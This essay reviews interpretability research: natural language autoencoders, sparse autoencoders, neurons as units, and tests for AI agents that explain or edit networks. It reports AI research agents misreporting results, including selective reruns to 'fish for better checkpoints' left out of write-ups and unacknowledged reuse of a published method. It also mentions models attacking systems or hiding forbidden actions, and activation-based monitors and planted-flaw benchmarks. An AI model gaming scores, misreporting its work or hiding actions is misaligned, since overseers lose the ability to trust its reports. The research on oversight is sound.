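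In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a short English text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The texts preserve 60–80% of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the text mentioned this plan. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added the result to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

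The remaining 20–40% of the variation might contain concepts that English cannot express, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". But it could equally be noise, or familiar details that did not fit into a short text.

A model can fail to express an idea that people already have words for, which is a reason not to treat missing information as a sign of an alien concept. In one experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer. A linear probe could detect this influence in the activations, but the autoencoder's English texts never mentioned the hint, even though "the hint caused the answer" is an ordinary idea.

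Rebuilding the activations accurately doesn't show that the words are right either. If the first copy wrote "cat" for every dog and the second copy reversed the swap, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate, but the text would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï proves that no rebuilding score can rule out such private codes. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a cruder version of the problem: some texts became garbled even as the rebuilding improved. They prevented this by first training the copies on readable summaries.

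Sparse autoencoders don't have to express features in English, so they are a more natural place to look for unnamed concepts. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover unknown concepts, though the method still attaches English labels to them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows how such labels can mislead. For each letter of the alphabet, the study looked in 36 sparse autoencoders for the unit that best covered words beginning with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 units closely matched the human concept. More often, the unit covered nearly all the right words but also many others with the letter near the start. A unit labelled "begins with b" might respond to "about" as well as "boat".

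English has no single word for this concept, but a short phrase describes it well. A more convincing case would be a feature that reliably changes a model's behaviour in a way that no English description in a prompt can reproduce, and that people can still learn to recognise from examples.

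## Whether AI could find new units for explaining neural networks

AI agents now run experiments on other neural networks and explain what they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods to answer a researcher's question. Such agents can examine far more of a network than people could by hand. But people chose which tools to give them, and in doing so chose the *unit of analysis*, the kind of part an explanation divides the network into, such as a neuron, feature or circuit.

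If the unit is poor, faster work will mostly produce more labels of the same quality. A better unit could shorten every later explanation, as the colour count does in the domino puzzle. Using AI to make AI understandable therefore depends partly on whether AI can improve the units as well as apply them.

### Answers that nobody can check exactly

Most of the successes in games and mathematics had an evaluator that wrong answers could not pass. FunSearch's skeleton built only valid cap sets, AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications had to reproduce the matrix product exactly, and Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

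Interpretability researchers have no test comparable to winning a game or checking a proof. A feature that seems to stand for Texas may do so only on common inputs, or it may track something that usually accompanies Texas. A powerful search makes this problem worse, because a program that tries a million candidates will find some that score well for the wrong reason. AlphaEvolve found such candidates when its score relied on approximate integrals.

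Researchers can check some claims exactly. If a small network has a limited number of possible inputs, the proof assistant Lean could confirm that a short program gives the same output as the network on all of them. But Lean would also accept a program that simply copied the network's weights, which explains nothing. An evaluator for explanations must therefore reward brevity or usefulness as well as correctness, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure either.

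Agreement with human experts is an obvious substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designed its own experiments on six circuits that people had already analysed. Its conclusions seemed to agree with the published ones, but a closer look revealed problems with this kind of evaluation, including that a language model may remember the published answer and that the answer may itself be incomplete. The method is also poorly suited to the search for new units, because an agent that described the network in better terms than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them.

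### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder shows how a search can improve its score and leave the unit unchanged. Its dictionary contains m directions, d₁ to dₘ, usually many more than the layer has activations. For each list of activations x, it gives every direction a strength fᵢ of zero or more and rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for assigning strengths to make this score as low as possible:

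‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term keeps most strengths at zero, so that each list of activations uses only a few directions. The number λ sets how much this *sparsity* counts.

The score is quick to compute and reflects partial progress, which suits a search program like AlphaEvolve. Such a program could probably improve both error and sparsity by changing the training method, the penalty or the size of the dictionary, but every candidate would still be a list of directions.

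Suppose, as an invented example, that a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, like the tip of the hand on a 24-hour clock. An autoencoder spaces its directions evenly around the circle and uses one at a time. Its average error, as a share of the hand's squared length, is:

| Directions in the dictionary | Directions in use at once | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 12 | 1 | 2.3% |
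| 24 | 1 | 0.6% |

The error falls without any loss of sparsity. With 24 directions, a researcher could correctly label one for each hour. But if the network adds three hours by turning the hand 45 degrees, describing this in terms of separate directions takes 24 facts, such as that one o'clock leads to four o'clock, whereas describing it as an angle takes one sentence.

Replacing the 24 directions with one angle would be a frame change. It would earn no credit, because the score rates only lists of directions, just as a score for arrangements of dominoes could not rate a colouring. A researcher might still notice that the directions form a circle, as people noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's program.

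Researchers had hoped that autoencoders would find a *canonical* set of units, one that is unique, complete and made of features that do not break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some units added information the smaller one had missed, so its set was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and found that many units from a large autoencoder were combinations of units from a smaller one. For example, a unit for Albert Einstein might combine "scientist", "Germany" and "famous".

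A larger dictionary therefore both fills gaps in a smaller one and divides the network differently. The score does not show which division is right, and Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for units by other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that a unit can have several meanings that are not apparent, and that units can duplicate one another. Networks may still have natural units, but this method does not identify them.

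### Neurons as the unit again

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire proposed returning to the oldest unit, the single neuron. Most of the field had stopped using neurons as units because many seemed *polysemantic*, responding to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. On that view, researchers have to separate the concepts with an autoencoder before they can study the network.

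In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to publish. When Cammarata retrained the image network on the same data with ordinary improvements to its design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Many responses that seem unrelated also share a history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

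Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. The figure depends on human judgement about what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

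- **Detection:** a second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire strongly in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the team disabled the neuron and filled in its strong activations from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.
- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

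The simulation result is the most convincing of the three, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. Researchers could also run the same tests on autoencoder features to compare the two kinds of unit directly. This comparison needs random units as a control, because an arbitrary direction can also look meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this kind of control to autoencoders.

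In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects that some do. The work is still a good example of how people and agents currently divide the labour. People questioned the standard unit and chose another, and agents then did much of the work of describing individual neurons.

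### Three tests that assume no unit

An AI system could propose a unit of its own only if the evaluator accepted explanations in any vocabulary. There are at least three ways to build such an evaluator.

Researchers could score an explanation by how well it helps a person or another model predict the network's behaviour on new inputs without seeing the network itself. This scoring would reward any unit that carries over to new cases, including an angle.

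A system could get a high score by describing common behaviour and ignoring rare exceptions. If a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 10,000 does, the explanation "it behaves well" is right 99.99% of the time. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that left out the tornadoes would still predict nearly all of its activity. Testers can choose inputs for which rival explanations give different predictions, but they can't easily find inputs that reveal an exception no explanation covers. They also need to measure how well the reader predicts without any explanation, because a reader who guesses well could make a useless explanation look informative.

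Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and test whether an agent finds it. Because they know the right answer, they can check the agent's answer whatever units it used. On one such benchmark, agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Those that used the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turn activations into English, did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

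However, an agent can pass this test without understanding the network's internals, by questioning the model until it misbehaves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that some interpretability agents rely entirely on behaviour. It also reports that activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, did not clearly help agents. An agent could also learn to recognise traces left by planting the flaws, which would not help it find flaws that arise naturally. And if false alarms are not penalised, it could pass by reporting every common flaw.

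A third test is to have the agent edit the network and predict the effects. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks, the numbers that training adjusts. Astra read 17,253 weights without tools and correctly identified the game the network had learned to play. It also changed roughly 130,000 weights (0.016%) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and the model's score on a test of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

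The rise is weaker evidence of better mathematics than it seems. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model got stuck repeating itself on 93% of the problems, a fault its makers had warned about. The edit reduced this to 33.1%. By default, with its long reasoning mode off, the unedited model already scores 44–52%. Astra's edits to a Google model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself raised that model's score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

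Astra found and repaired a cause of the loops without a fixed unit of analysis, which is impressive. But a score based only on improvement would encourage agents to start from a badly configured model, and would reward a lucky edit as much as an informed one. A better test would require the agent to state in advance which behaviour will change, by how much, and what will stay the same. Maier also warns in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that the eight experiments by Takehi and colleagues vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers.

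A wrong explanation could pass any one of these tests, but passing all three would be much harder. Even then, an agent might predict and edit a network very well without being able to tell people how. The tests would have to include a human reader to reward explanations that people can learn.

### Agents without a fixed score

Current tests of agents in interpretability mostly set the unit of explanation in advance. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do their own research on sparse autoencoders, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests how well they explain circuits. Two studies of AI research in general give better evidence about what agents do when nobody gives them a method.

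Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way to train a language model further. The human benchmark was SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% when adjusted for how much it slowed training. The gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

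Both systems also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

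Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so both had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they did not have to invent it.

This experiment had a numerical score, but the one Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did not. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to graphics chips. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect that a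 model for tables of data is receiving unfamiliar inputs.

The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small or badly designed tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

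The second question is close to interpretability, because the agent looked for useful signals inside the model. It tried six statistics of its own design, none of which helped, and wrote a paper about this negative result. The reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no internal signal could help. An agent that abandoned a new unit of analysis after six unsuccessful measurements would make the same mistake.

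The agents could also get AI reviews of their drafts. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept their basic approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a training signal for better research. But both papers in their study were bad, so the results would look the same whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything. Reviewing new units would be harder, because the reviewer would have to accept good work that departs from what it has learned to expect.

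Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures, so a fault in the original setup probably doesn't explain them. All of these systems except Astra and Fable 5.1 are at least a generation behind the strongest models of December 2026, so the results may understate what agents can do.

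### Whether success in mathematics carries over

An optimist can reply that the proofs of autumn 2026 required the kind of invention these agents lacked. The Unique Games proof contains a code that specialists had not thought of, and the Riemann proof uses theta lifts in a new way. If AI can invent intermediate objects to reach a mathematical goal, it might also invent units of analysis for a goal in interpretability, such as predicting a model's failures.

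AI is also speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation organisation METR found in a report on Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

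These figures measure how fast models become more capable, which researchers can score with benchmarks, but not how well anyone understands the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Decoder reports a more ambitious description from Anthropic, in which people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Even in that description, Claude handles the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and a new unit of analysis would be one of those shifts.

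The proofs also had a clear standard of success, which was that every step had to be correct. A model could therefore try strange constructions. In interpretability, a strange explanation that scores well may be a discovery or may just exploit the scoring method, and it takes further experiments to tell which. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the biggest question that AI-generated scientific ideas raise for policymakers and funders.

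This reply is strong but does not rule out progress. Nobody gave OpenAI's model a numerical score for the unit distance problem, and physicists and biologists use predictions and experiments, not proof checkers, to decide which new concepts to adopt. Experiments on neural networks are unusually easy to run, because a researcher can copy a network, change any part of it and run it again. The more serious obstacle is that the agents in both studies misjudged or misreported their own experiments. Mathematicians can catch such errors with a proof checker, but interpretability researchers would have to check the work themselves.

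### Less emphasis on complete explanation

Some of the largest interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from looking for a complete set of parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

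Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to divide networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. The team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes a growing need to know what models are "thinking". Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Work on tools that translate activations into text has progressed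 further than work on complete explanation. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The change is only weak evidence that better units don't exist, because urgent safety work would be a good reason to postpone the search even if they did. The change may also help the search indirectly. Researchers can test a monitor on incidents whose causes they have established by other means, and they can use the same test whether the monitor relies on neurons, features or something nobody has named. But the test measures only whether the monitor raises the alarm at the right moments, not whether it explains why the model misbehaved.
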